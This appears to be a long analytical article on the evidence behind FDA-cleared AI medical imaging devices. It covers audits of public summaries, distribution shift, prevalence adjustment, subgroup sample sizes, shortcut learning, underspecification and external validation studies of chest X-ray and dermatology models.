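In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard. They searched the FDA's summary pages for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, and searched the medical literature for published outcome studies. Of 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025, they could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission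 to hospital.

Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer. The main measure in 28 was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of health. Nine included a subgroup analysis, and only three of those covered race or ethnicity. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective.

The team acknowledges that its method misses any trial that a company ran but did not mention in its summary. Even if the true number of devices with outcome trials were ten times higher, it would be only 30, or about 2%. There is therefore very little public evidence that these products make patients healthier.

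The count is much less informative about testing in new populations. If the imagined company had tested its software on 5,000 stored X-rays from twelve hospitals whose data was not used in training, that would be a strong external validation. But companies seldom register such studies as trials, so the product would probably have counted among the 1,323 devices with no trial.

### Robustness in 58% of summaries, or 27%

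Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, come closest to covering the two questions a regulator has to rank, because they looked for evidence on both varied settings and robustness. They downloaded 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and searched them by computer for 19 keywords, including "robustness", "bias" and "repeatability". Seven researchers then judged whether each hit was real evidence or a passing mention. They scored the summaries on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI.

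The principles of robustness, universality and fairness matter most here. A summary scored for robustness if it described stress tests, tests with noise, handling of missing data, estimates of uncertainty or tests on images acquired in different ways. It scored for universality if the company had validated the product across several cohorts, institutions or devices, or on external data. It scored for fairness if it described subgroup analyses or efforts to reduce bias.

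The abstract reports robustness evidence in 57.6% of summaries (299 of 519). But the team started with 1,105 summaries and dropped 586 before the main analysis because they contained no relevant evidence. An estimate of how common robustness evidence is among authorised devices should include those 586, which lowers the share to 27.1% (299 of 1,105).

| Evidence in the summary | Number | Share of the 519 included | Share of all 1,105 |
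|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| None of the six principles | 128 of the 519; 714 of all 1,105 | 24.7% | 64.6% |

The largest change is in the last row, where the share of summaries with no evidence on any principle rises from about a quarter in the paper to nearly two-thirds on the full count (586 + 128 = 714).

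The right-hand column is accurate only if the dropped summaries contained no relevant information. Some may have, because the keyword list doesn't include "noise", "artifact", "subgroup" or "multi-site", and a company could describe a test at five hospitals without using any of the 19 terms. The team also read summaries without keyword hits to catch such cases, which should have reduced the problem, but 27%, 16% and 12% are best treated as low estimates.

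Salih and colleagues report that the evidence classed as robustness was mainly about repeatability, reproducibility and test–retest reliability. Getting nearly the same score from two clear X-rays of one patient does not show how a device would perform on grainy ones. The paper does not separately count the summaries that describe a test with added noise. Those summaries would be only part of the 27%, and probably a small part.

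The share of included summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with universality evidence reached 45.5% in 2024 and then fell sharply. The chance that a summary covered three or more of the six principles hardly changed over the five years.

### Why the counts differ

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a large language model, to classify 1,227 summaries dating from 1995 to 2025. They compared its answers with the labels that Wu and colleagues had assigned by hand to the first 130. The two matched in 97% of cases on whether a study was prospective, and in 86% on whether it used more than one site. Across all the summaries, the share describing a prospective study stayed at around 10%, while the share mentioning several sites rose from 20% to over 50%.

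| Audit | Devices or summaries | How the team extracted the data | Prospective study | Several test sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | By hand | 53 (7.7%) | Number of sites given for 127 (18.4%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | From the FDA's website | 53 (5.9%) | – |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 | Keywords, then by hand | – | 174 (15.7%), including tests on several devices |
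| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | Language model | About 10% | Rose from 20% to over 50% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Links to a trial registry | 30 (2.2%) | – |

Estimates of the share of products tested at several sites range from about 16% to more than half. An earlier audit by Khunte and colleagues found that 33.8% of products were tested on multicentre data and 2% on data from a single centre, with the number of centres unspecified for the other 64.2% (AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*). The estimates cover different periods and use different definitions. Li's model counted any mention of several sites. Salih's team counted a summary only if their keyword search found it and the passage amounted to evidence of testing at several sites. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* counted only summaries that gave a number.

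Li's figure is probably the best estimate of how many summaries at least mention several sites, since a model that reads every summary in full can find tests that a keyword search would miss. But it isn't a count of external validations, because the sites mentioned may all have supplied training images, as the imagined company's three teaching hospitals did.

### Untested or undisclosed

All of these teams counted what companies disclosed. The share of devices with a disclosed test is the share that were tested multiplied by the share of those whose makers mentioned the test. For universality, the disclosed share is 16%. If every company that ran such a test described it in the summary, the true share is also 16%. If only one in three did, the true share is 47%, and if only one in six did, it is 94%. The summaries alone can't show which is right, or whether the rise in multi-site testing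 since the 1990s reflects better tests or fuller summaries.

In *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argue that critics often mistake a lack of transparency for a lack of rigour. This is their main objection to the audits. They base it partly on what they call unwritten rules, which they learned while developing several FDA-cleared products. In their experience, the FDA expects test data to come from multiple clinical sites that supplied no training data, and from patients who resemble the intended population (Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*). They suspect that nearly all AI products that measure things on scans were tested on real patients' data, even where the summary doesn't mention it.

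They also point out that transparency declines as a company modifies a product and files again. The survey *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* is consistent with this. It found no reported clinical testing for 12 of 61 devices that went through a conventional 510(k), and for four of seven that used the special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a company's own device. The companies may not have tested the new versions of those four on patients' data, or the relevant studies may be in the files for the old versions.

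This testimony comes from developers who have been through the process. They have first-hand knowledge that nobody working from public summaries can match, but outsiders can't check what they say. Their account is more believable because the FDA's draft guidance is much the same as the unwritten rules they describe, and the agency has said that it put every file for one type of product on hold, partly over performance testing. Diab and Lotter are also more credible because, according to Carey, they want stricter testing: reader studies for all AI that removes noise from images or reconstructs them, prospective studies for devices that interpret images on their own, and an end to the option of validating AI measuring tools without clinical data.

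Abulibdeh's team also conceded to AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency has sources that clinicians cannot read.

The objection works better for new populations than for noise. Reviewers apparently ask for outside sites, so a company that doesn't mention them may well have used some. But neither the special controls for image-reading software nor the draft guidance calls for tests on deliberately degraded images, and Diab and Lotter's account, as Carey reports it, has no unwritten rule to that effect. A company therefore has little regulatory reason to run one. If it ran one anyway and the software did well, it would have a selling point and every reason to publish it. So when a summary contains nothing about noise, the likelier explanation is that nobody ran the test. (Scanners and noise-removal products are an exception, since laboratory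 measurements of image quality are a normal part of their files.)

Whether a company skipped external validation or ran it and left it out of the public summary matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. Either way, the hospital can't learn from the public file whether the software was tested on patients like its own. A regulator needs to know which happened, because the remedies differ. Tests that were run but not reported require only a longer summary, which costs almost nothing, while tests that were never run require a new rule, which costs money and delays products.

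### How the FDA could find out

The FDA holds both the full files and the public summaries, so it could determine whether tests missing from the summaries were never done or just not disclosed. It could draw 200 submissions at random and have reviewers fill in the same form twice, once from the confidential file and once from the summary. The form would ask whether the company tested at sites outside the training data, whether it gave results for each subgroup with confidence intervals, and whether it altered any images to see what the software would miss. Suppose 150 of the summaries don't mention outside sites. If 130 of the matching files contain such a test, the problem is mainly disclosure, whereas if only 20 do, it is mainly a lack of testing. The agency would need to publish only the totals, which wouldn't reveal any company's secrets.

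Outsiders could learn more about what was tested by reading the labelling. Delfino and colleagues note that a device's labelling typically includes a summary of its validation, in addition to what the FDA puts in its public databases. Windecker's team looked only at the FDA's website. Comparing labelling with the public summaries for a few hundred devices would at least show how many tests companies describe to their customers but leave out of the public file.

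Diab and Lotter recommend a mandatory checklist for the validation section of future 510(k) summaries, which would require companies to write "not done" instead of leaving a subject out. They also propose a database of performance tests run by third parties. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a 2023 review, had already conceded that the summaries may lack information that some readers need.

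### Europe, where there are no files to audit

Nobody can repeat these audits for devices sold in the European Union. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues noted that Europe had no public list of AI devices with a CE mark, and that its general device database, EUDAMED, was not yet fully open. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. The Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to verify that the clinical evidence is adequate (quoted in *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI). But normally only the manufacturer, the notified body and the authorities see the manufacturer's clinical evaluation and the notified body's assessment of it. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which excludes most software that reads scans.

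As a result, outsiders can't count how many products were externally validated before certification, or compare notified bodies. If one body requires data from new hospitals and another accepts data from the hospitals that supplied the training images, only the companies and the authorities could notice. Britain is no more open, as the MHRA's public register names manufacturers and devices but gives no test results.

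Researchers have had to rely on what companies choose to publish. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, from 2024, scored the public documentation of 14 products on the European market for transparency. Products with a peer-reviewed publication scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and those without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. An older survey found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 CE-marked products.

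*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. Walston and colleagues searched PubMed and a register of CE-marked products and found 545 published validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. More than half of the products (135) had just one study. In 392 studies the researchers described their patients by sex, age or race, but they gave both a group's size and the product's performance on it in only 77. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were neither better nor worse in this respect. These findings don't show what the notified bodies saw, because companies don't have to publish the evidence they submit, and a published study may date from after certification.

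Walston and colleagues also worked out how much an overall figure can hide. If a product's overall sensitivity is S, and a group makes up a share x of the diseased patients, the lowest sensitivity the group can have is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The worst case arises when every missed patient belongs to that group. Their example is Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies they collected. If women are 47% of the diseased patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero. The imagined company's software found 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, and if ten of the 100 patients had their X-rays taken on old machines, all ten misses could be theirs.

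## Why a good result in one population may not hold in another

An average can hide a weak group even when the software is far from the worst case that Walston and colleagues calculated. Suppose the imagined chest X-ray software has an overall sensitivity of 90%, and old machines take the X-rays of 5% of the patients with a collapsed lung. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = 0.05 × (sensitivity on old machines) + 0.95 × (sensitivity on the rest)

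Suppose old machines take 5% of the X-rays of patients who have the disease, and the software's sensitivity is 60% on those X-rays and 91.6% on the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 90%. At a hospital where old machines take half of these X-rays, overall sensitivity falls to about 76%, although the software performs the same within each group. A company that had measured both groups could have predicted this drop. Other drops are harder to predict, and how hard depends on what differs between the two places.

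### Three kinds of distribution shift

Call the image X and the diagnosis Y. P(X) is how often each kind of image turns up, and P(Y) is how often each diagnosis does. P(Y|X) is the chance of a diagnosis given the image, and P(X|Y) is the chance of an image given the diagnosis. Two equivalent formulas describe any set of patients:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Distribution shift means that at least one of these parts differs between the development data and the hospital.

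| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Can a developer correct it without new diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (covariate shift) | How often each kind of image occurs; a given image still means the same | More of the patients are over eighty | Partly, if the training data contain enough similar images |
| Prevalence shift (label shift) | How common the disease is; it still looks the same | The software moves from an emergency department to routine check-ups | Yes |
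| Concept shift | What a given image means | Two hospitals disagree on whether a thin rim of air counts as a pneumothorax | No, unless strong assumptions hold |

Developers usually correct for input shift by reweighting. They collect unlabelled images from the new hospital and weight each training image by how common such images are there, divided by how common they are in the training data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. The town with many old tuberculosis scars is close to that situation. If 20 of the 200,000 training X-rays show such scars and a fifth of the town's patients have them, each of those 20 images gets a weight of 2,000, and the model has only those 20 images to represent a fifth of the town's patients.

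*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats a change of scanner as input shift. This is correct only if the same image means the same thing on both machines. If a new machine produces paler images, a shade of grey that used to mean lung tissue may now mean air, and reweighting the training images won't correct the mismatch. Castro and colleagues classify scanner changes separately, as acquisition shift, for which developers typically align the images and standardise their brightness.

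Concept shift is the hardest to repair. Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project in which some centres use slightly different grading scales, or have trainees rather than senior radiologists label the images. Somebody may then have to relabel part of the data. A disease can also take a different physical form in another population, and the developer can't correct for that without strong assumptions about the difference.

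Testing a medical AI on a new population costs more than testing it for noise, because the company has to establish the diagnosis of every new patient. Adding grain to an X-ray doesn't change whether the lung has collapsed, so the company can test for noise with the diagnoses it already has.

### When the disease is rarer

A doctor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

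PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose software detects collapsed lungs with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 emergency patients, 10% of whom have a collapsed lung, it flags 90 of the 100 with the condition and 90 of the 900 without it, so 50% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 people at a routine check-up, where the prevalence is 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 with the condition and 99 of the 990 without it, so 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

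If the disease looks the same in both places, the developer can adjust the scores without a single new diagnosis. Suppose a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of disease in the emergency department, which is odds of 1 to 1. The adjustment multiplies those odds by the new odds of disease and divides by the old ones:

new odds = 1 × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.091

Odds of 0.091 are a probability of 8.3%. The ranking of the patients doesn't change, but doctors now know what a score means and can choose a threshold accordingly.

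The developer still needs the new prevalence, which medical records or epidemiological studies may supply. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate it from the model's own outputs on unlabelled cases. With only two possible answers, the method comes down to a line of algebra:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

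If the software flags 14% of X-rays at the new hospital, the estimated prevalence is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 5%. The method fails if the assumption about appearance is wrong. If the prevalence is 5% but old scars have cut the specificity to 80%, the software flags 23.5% of patients and the formula gives a prevalence of 17%. The estimate is too high because the software flagged scars as collapsed lungs, and the unlabelled data would not reveal this error.

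Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of adjustment on 30 medical image tasks, from X-rays to pictures of the retina. When they changed the balance of diagnoses without adjusting the models, accuracy differed from the original test result by as much as 18 percentage points. Adjusting the scores reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by a quarter in the tasks with two possible answers. They created each shift by drawing the diagnoses in new proportions from the same collection of images, so the appearance of the disease stayed the same. Moving a model to another hospital may change both the balance of diagnoses and the appearance of the disease, and Godau and colleagues still call validation on the new hospital's data indispensable.

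Sensitivity and specificity can change too, although the formula for PPV treats them as fixed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests go wrong mostly on borderline patients, so accuracy depends on how many of the patients are borderline. In their hypothetical example, a doctor considers a new test for bacterial infection, and 10% of the doctor's patients are infected. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. With those values, a positive result would be right 78% of the time. A study of the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives 50% at the same prevalence. The first figure was too high because the clinic study contained few borderline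 patients.

The effect is common in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. For the chest X-ray software, the risk is that teaching hospitals see large lung collapses while a small clinic sees slight ones.

### How many patients a subgroup needs

Measuring a weak group directly avoids most of these assumptions, but it takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, the company needs 139 patients with the disease. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) divides this number by the prevalence to find how many patients a study must enrol. At a prevalence of 10%, the study needs 1,390 consecutive patients. If the subgroup makes up 5% of patients, the company has to go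 through 27,800 patients to find 1,390 who belong to it.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a laboratory test for respiratory infections, had this problem. By the same formula and assumptions, it needed 1,383 participants, and it had 1,482 usable specimens. But the 10% prevalence was an average over all the infections on the panel, so there could still be too few positive specimens for the rarer ones. The protocol allowed stored and artificially prepared specimens to be added to make up the difference.

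The chest X-ray company can similarly take cases from archives. It picks 139 patients from the subgroup who had a collapsed lung and 139 who did not, for a total of 278 instead of 27,800. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), an advisory guidance on detection software, permits this enrichment because it makes studies smaller and less burdensome.

Enriching the study with ill patients most obviously biases the predictive value. Half of the 278 patients are ill, so with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a flag is correct 90% of the time in the study but only 50% of the time in the emergency department. The company can correct this by using a prevalence figure from outside the study. In a reader study, radiologists may also notice that collapsed lungs are unusually common and start reporting them more often.

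A bias in how the company finds its cases is harder to correct. Suppose it searches old radiology reports for the word "pneumothorax". The search misses every collapsed lung that the original radiologist overlooked, and those collapses are mostly small. If the overlooked cases are a fifth of the total, and the software finds 60% of them and 97.5% of the rest, its true sensitivity is 90%. A test on the archived cases would give 97.5%, and knowing the correct prevalence would not fix the error.

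The FDA also encourages companies to add difficult cases, which it calls stress testing, as long as they fall within the intended population. It advises against choosing cases by how the device performs on them. It does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a statistically significant result unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

Confidence intervals can be unreliable in small groups. For nine successes in ten, the simplest textbook formula gives a range from 71% to 109%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. (The range of 60% to 98% given earlier for ten old-machine patients comes from Wilson's method, which is better.) *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports simulations in which simple intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time in groups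 of ten. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval could require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the study.

Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the software is equally good in twenty groups and the company tests each for a difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which for twenty groups lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. But the correction can hide real gaps. Suppose the software finds 15 of 20 collapsed lungs in one group and 342 of 380 in everyone else, a gap of 15 percentage points. The p-value is about 0.035, which is significant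 for a single comparison but not for one of twenty, so a company could truthfully report no significant differences between groups. Regulators would learn more from the estimates and their confidence intervals.

### Shortcut learning

A large test can still mislead if the model has learned to spot chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Suppose a drain is visible in 80% of the training X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of those without. A model that responded only to the drain would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in an internal test, but a sensitivity of zero in an emergency department where no patient has had a drain yet.

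Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that merely accompanies the disease in the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. In a well-known case similar to the FDA's ruler example, a skin cancer model relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

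As with the ruler, testing at a new site exposes the shortcut only if the site's routine differs. A fourth teaching hospital that also X-rays most of its patients after inserting the drain would report 80% sensitivity again. One hospital with a different routine is therefore more useful for detecting the shortcut than ten with the same routine.

Developers can also search for shortcuts directly by altering images. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. It found strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the same analysis found no sign of a shortcut even though other methods suggested one, so a model that passes such a test may still use shortcuts. *RoentMod* added one synthetic disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, and existing models then gave higher scores for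 other diseases as well. Some of that rise may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia.

### Models that tie on the usual test

Training usually starts from random numbers, so a company that trains the same network twice on the same X-rays gets two different models. Both may have an AUC of 0.95 on the usual test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test. The models may still behave differently on other data, and the company can't use the test to choose between them.

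Underspecification is a different problem from the ink example. Ink predicted cancer in the training data, so using it could improve any model's accuracy on those data. With underspecification, the training data don't determine which cues a model should use, so the cues it learns depend on chance.

The team, most of whom worked at Google, trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test of 3,712 images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between scores and actual rates of disease) on the four familiar camera types but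 markedly different calibration on the new one.

A second experiment, with ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. The versions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. For one of the darker types the variation looked systematic (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues describe this as exploratory, and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four skin types tested. They had only 109 images of the darkest type they analysed, too few to conclude much.

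The researchers also trained 50 versions of a model on everyday photographs. Accuracy varied between versions with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A version's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones, so a company can't find the model most robust to damaged images by picking the one with the highest accuracy on clean ones.

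The random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, can change a model's error rates even on familiar data. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) compared two training runs that differed only in their seed. Their false-positive rates on clean slides were 4.15% and 2.82%. According to the study, the seed mostly affects the trade-off between false positives and misses rather than how good the model is. If that holds more widely, resetting the operating threshold would remove part of the problem, although doing so for a new camera would require images with known diagnoses.

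Underspecification also weakens claims that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of papers on medical image classification had more than a 5% chance of making such a claim falsely. That estimate did not account for differences between training runs.

A regulator reviews one locked model, but the company may later retrain it under a predetermined change control plan. The new version may match the original's overall sensitivity and still do worse on older machines. This is a reason to repeat the subgroup tests for every release. Similarly, two products compared in a 510(k) application may have equal results on similar test sets but be far from equivalent in a hospital that resembles neither test set.

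### What no finite test can guarantee

Suppose the software detects the collapsed lung in all 300 test patients who have one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this perfect result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that rate is still just compatible with the test. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut for surgeons. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/n. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need to test 3,000 patients with collapsed lungs without a miss.

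The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 X-rays come from 60 patients, five each, and the software tends to succeed or fail on all five of a patient's X-rays together, the limit is closer to 3/60, or 5%.

A confidence interval for a test result applies only to patients like those tested. André and colleagues note that the usual methods treat the test set as a random sample from some larger population. The interval describes how the result would vary between samples from that population. If a model is tested at three teaching hospitals, adding 10,000 patients from those hospitals would give a very precise figure for them, but the interval would not cover the difference between them and a district hospital. A test also can't include diseases that don't exist yet. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a new disease appearing during a pandemic,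 and no chest X-ray collection from 2018 could have contained COVID-19.

A claim about performance in a new population needs an assumption about how that population differs from the one tested. If only the mix of known groups changes, the company can recalculate the average. If only the prevalence changes, it can recalculate the predictive value. In both cases, it should explain why nothing else is likely to differ. The best check is to test the AI on a few hundred diagnosed cases from the new hospital.

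Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a policy paper for the Paragon Health Institute, argues that a test set with the right mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups is not enough. A patient from a well-represented group may still have an unusual image because of their anatomy, the equipment or the technician's technique. Coleman proposes voluntary software that would compare each patient's image with the device's training and test data and warn the doctor if it is an outlier. This could catch much of the input shift, but it would probably miss the chest-drain problem, because an untreated patient's X-ray may look ordinary.

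The test results would support the broadest claim if the company had chosen its test hospitals at random from all those that might buy the software. The number of hospitals would then matter as well as the number of patients. If the software performs acceptably at all n test hospitals, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would perform unacceptably is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 22% for twelve hospitals and 63% for three, the number of sites that the FDA's draft guidance says may be appropriate.

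## Tests on hospitals and patients outside the training data

The cheapest way to test a finished model on new patients is to run it on stored images from other hospitals and compare its output with the recorded diagnoses. This doesn't affect anyone's care, so a company can do it before its product goes on sale. The best-known studies of this kind tested research models that never went through an approval process, and they found several reasons why a good result at one hospital can fail to hold at another.

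### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained deep learning models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing. They collected 158,323 X-rays in total. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether deep learning models for radiology work on outside data.

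| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five outside results were significantly worse than the matching internal results. The other two came from Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

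Much of the worst-looking fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, came from an inflated internal AUC. Pneumonia appeared on 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of the NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The model could also have used the hospital to rank patients, because a network trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues tested the joint model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of those hospitals.

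They confirmed the explanation by resampling the training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. When they made it roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the AUC rose on the internal test but not in Indiana. A company that pools test images from an emergency department and a check-up clinic could get a misleadingly high AUC in the same way. A regulator can detect this by asking for the AUC at each site.

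### Patients whom models wrongly call healthy

A model can perform poorly on new patients even when they come from a hospital in its training data. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three large American collections of chest X-rays, 707,626 images in all, and tested them on other patients from the same collections. They measured how often a model labelled an ill patient "no finding". In the collection from Boston, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance that covers many people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

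The pattern differed in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the figure for the over-80s is based on just 37 images. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying, which may partly explain the difference.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If the models were simply worse at reading these patients' X-rays, both kinds of error should have increased. The pattern looks more like the result of using a single operating threshold that suits some groups better than others. The labels are a weak point because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook more disease in women, some women with disease are labeled healthy, and a model that also misses it is scored as correct. The true gaps could then be larger than the measured ones.

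Newer models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text, and found that the rate of missed disease in the Boston collection differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Developers can shrink such gaps during training by giving more weight to the group with the worst results, or by penalising the network for storing information about age or race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether these corrections still work at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and ran them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

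The corrections worked in Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some corrected models closed that gap while keeping a similar AUC. Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high one elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In five of them, including pneumothorax broken down by sex and race together, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the link was positive but weak.

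Another of Yang and colleagues' models, trained on X-rays from Stanford in California, missed disease equally often in men and women there. In Boston, its miss rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. Subgroup results from Stanford would not have revealed this difference, so regulators need results from new hospitals to know how a model performs for subgroups there. Yang and colleagues found that models that stored the least information about patients' age, sex and race were fairer at other hospitals on average. This finding is useful to a developer with no outside data, but an average over 42 comparisons does not guarantee that a particular product will be fairer.

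### Skin tone and skin disease

When a model does badly on a new group, the most visible difference may not be the cause. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result. They matched dark-skinned patients with light-skinned ones by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph, and tested three models that distinguish cancers from harmless lesions.

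| Model | AUC in earlier tests | AUC on the Stanford photographs | Common diseases only | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

ModelDerm, DeepDerm and HAM 10000 all did worse on dark skin. But skin tone can't account for most of the overall drop, because the AUC on the lightest skin was also far below the earlier figures. Leaving out uncommon diseases recovers about a third of the drop for ModelDerm, a quarter for DeepDerm and a sixth for HAM 10000. Much of the rest may come from harder cases and different cameras. Doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. HAM 10000 was also trained only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, while the Stanford photographs typically came from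 a clinic's smartphone.

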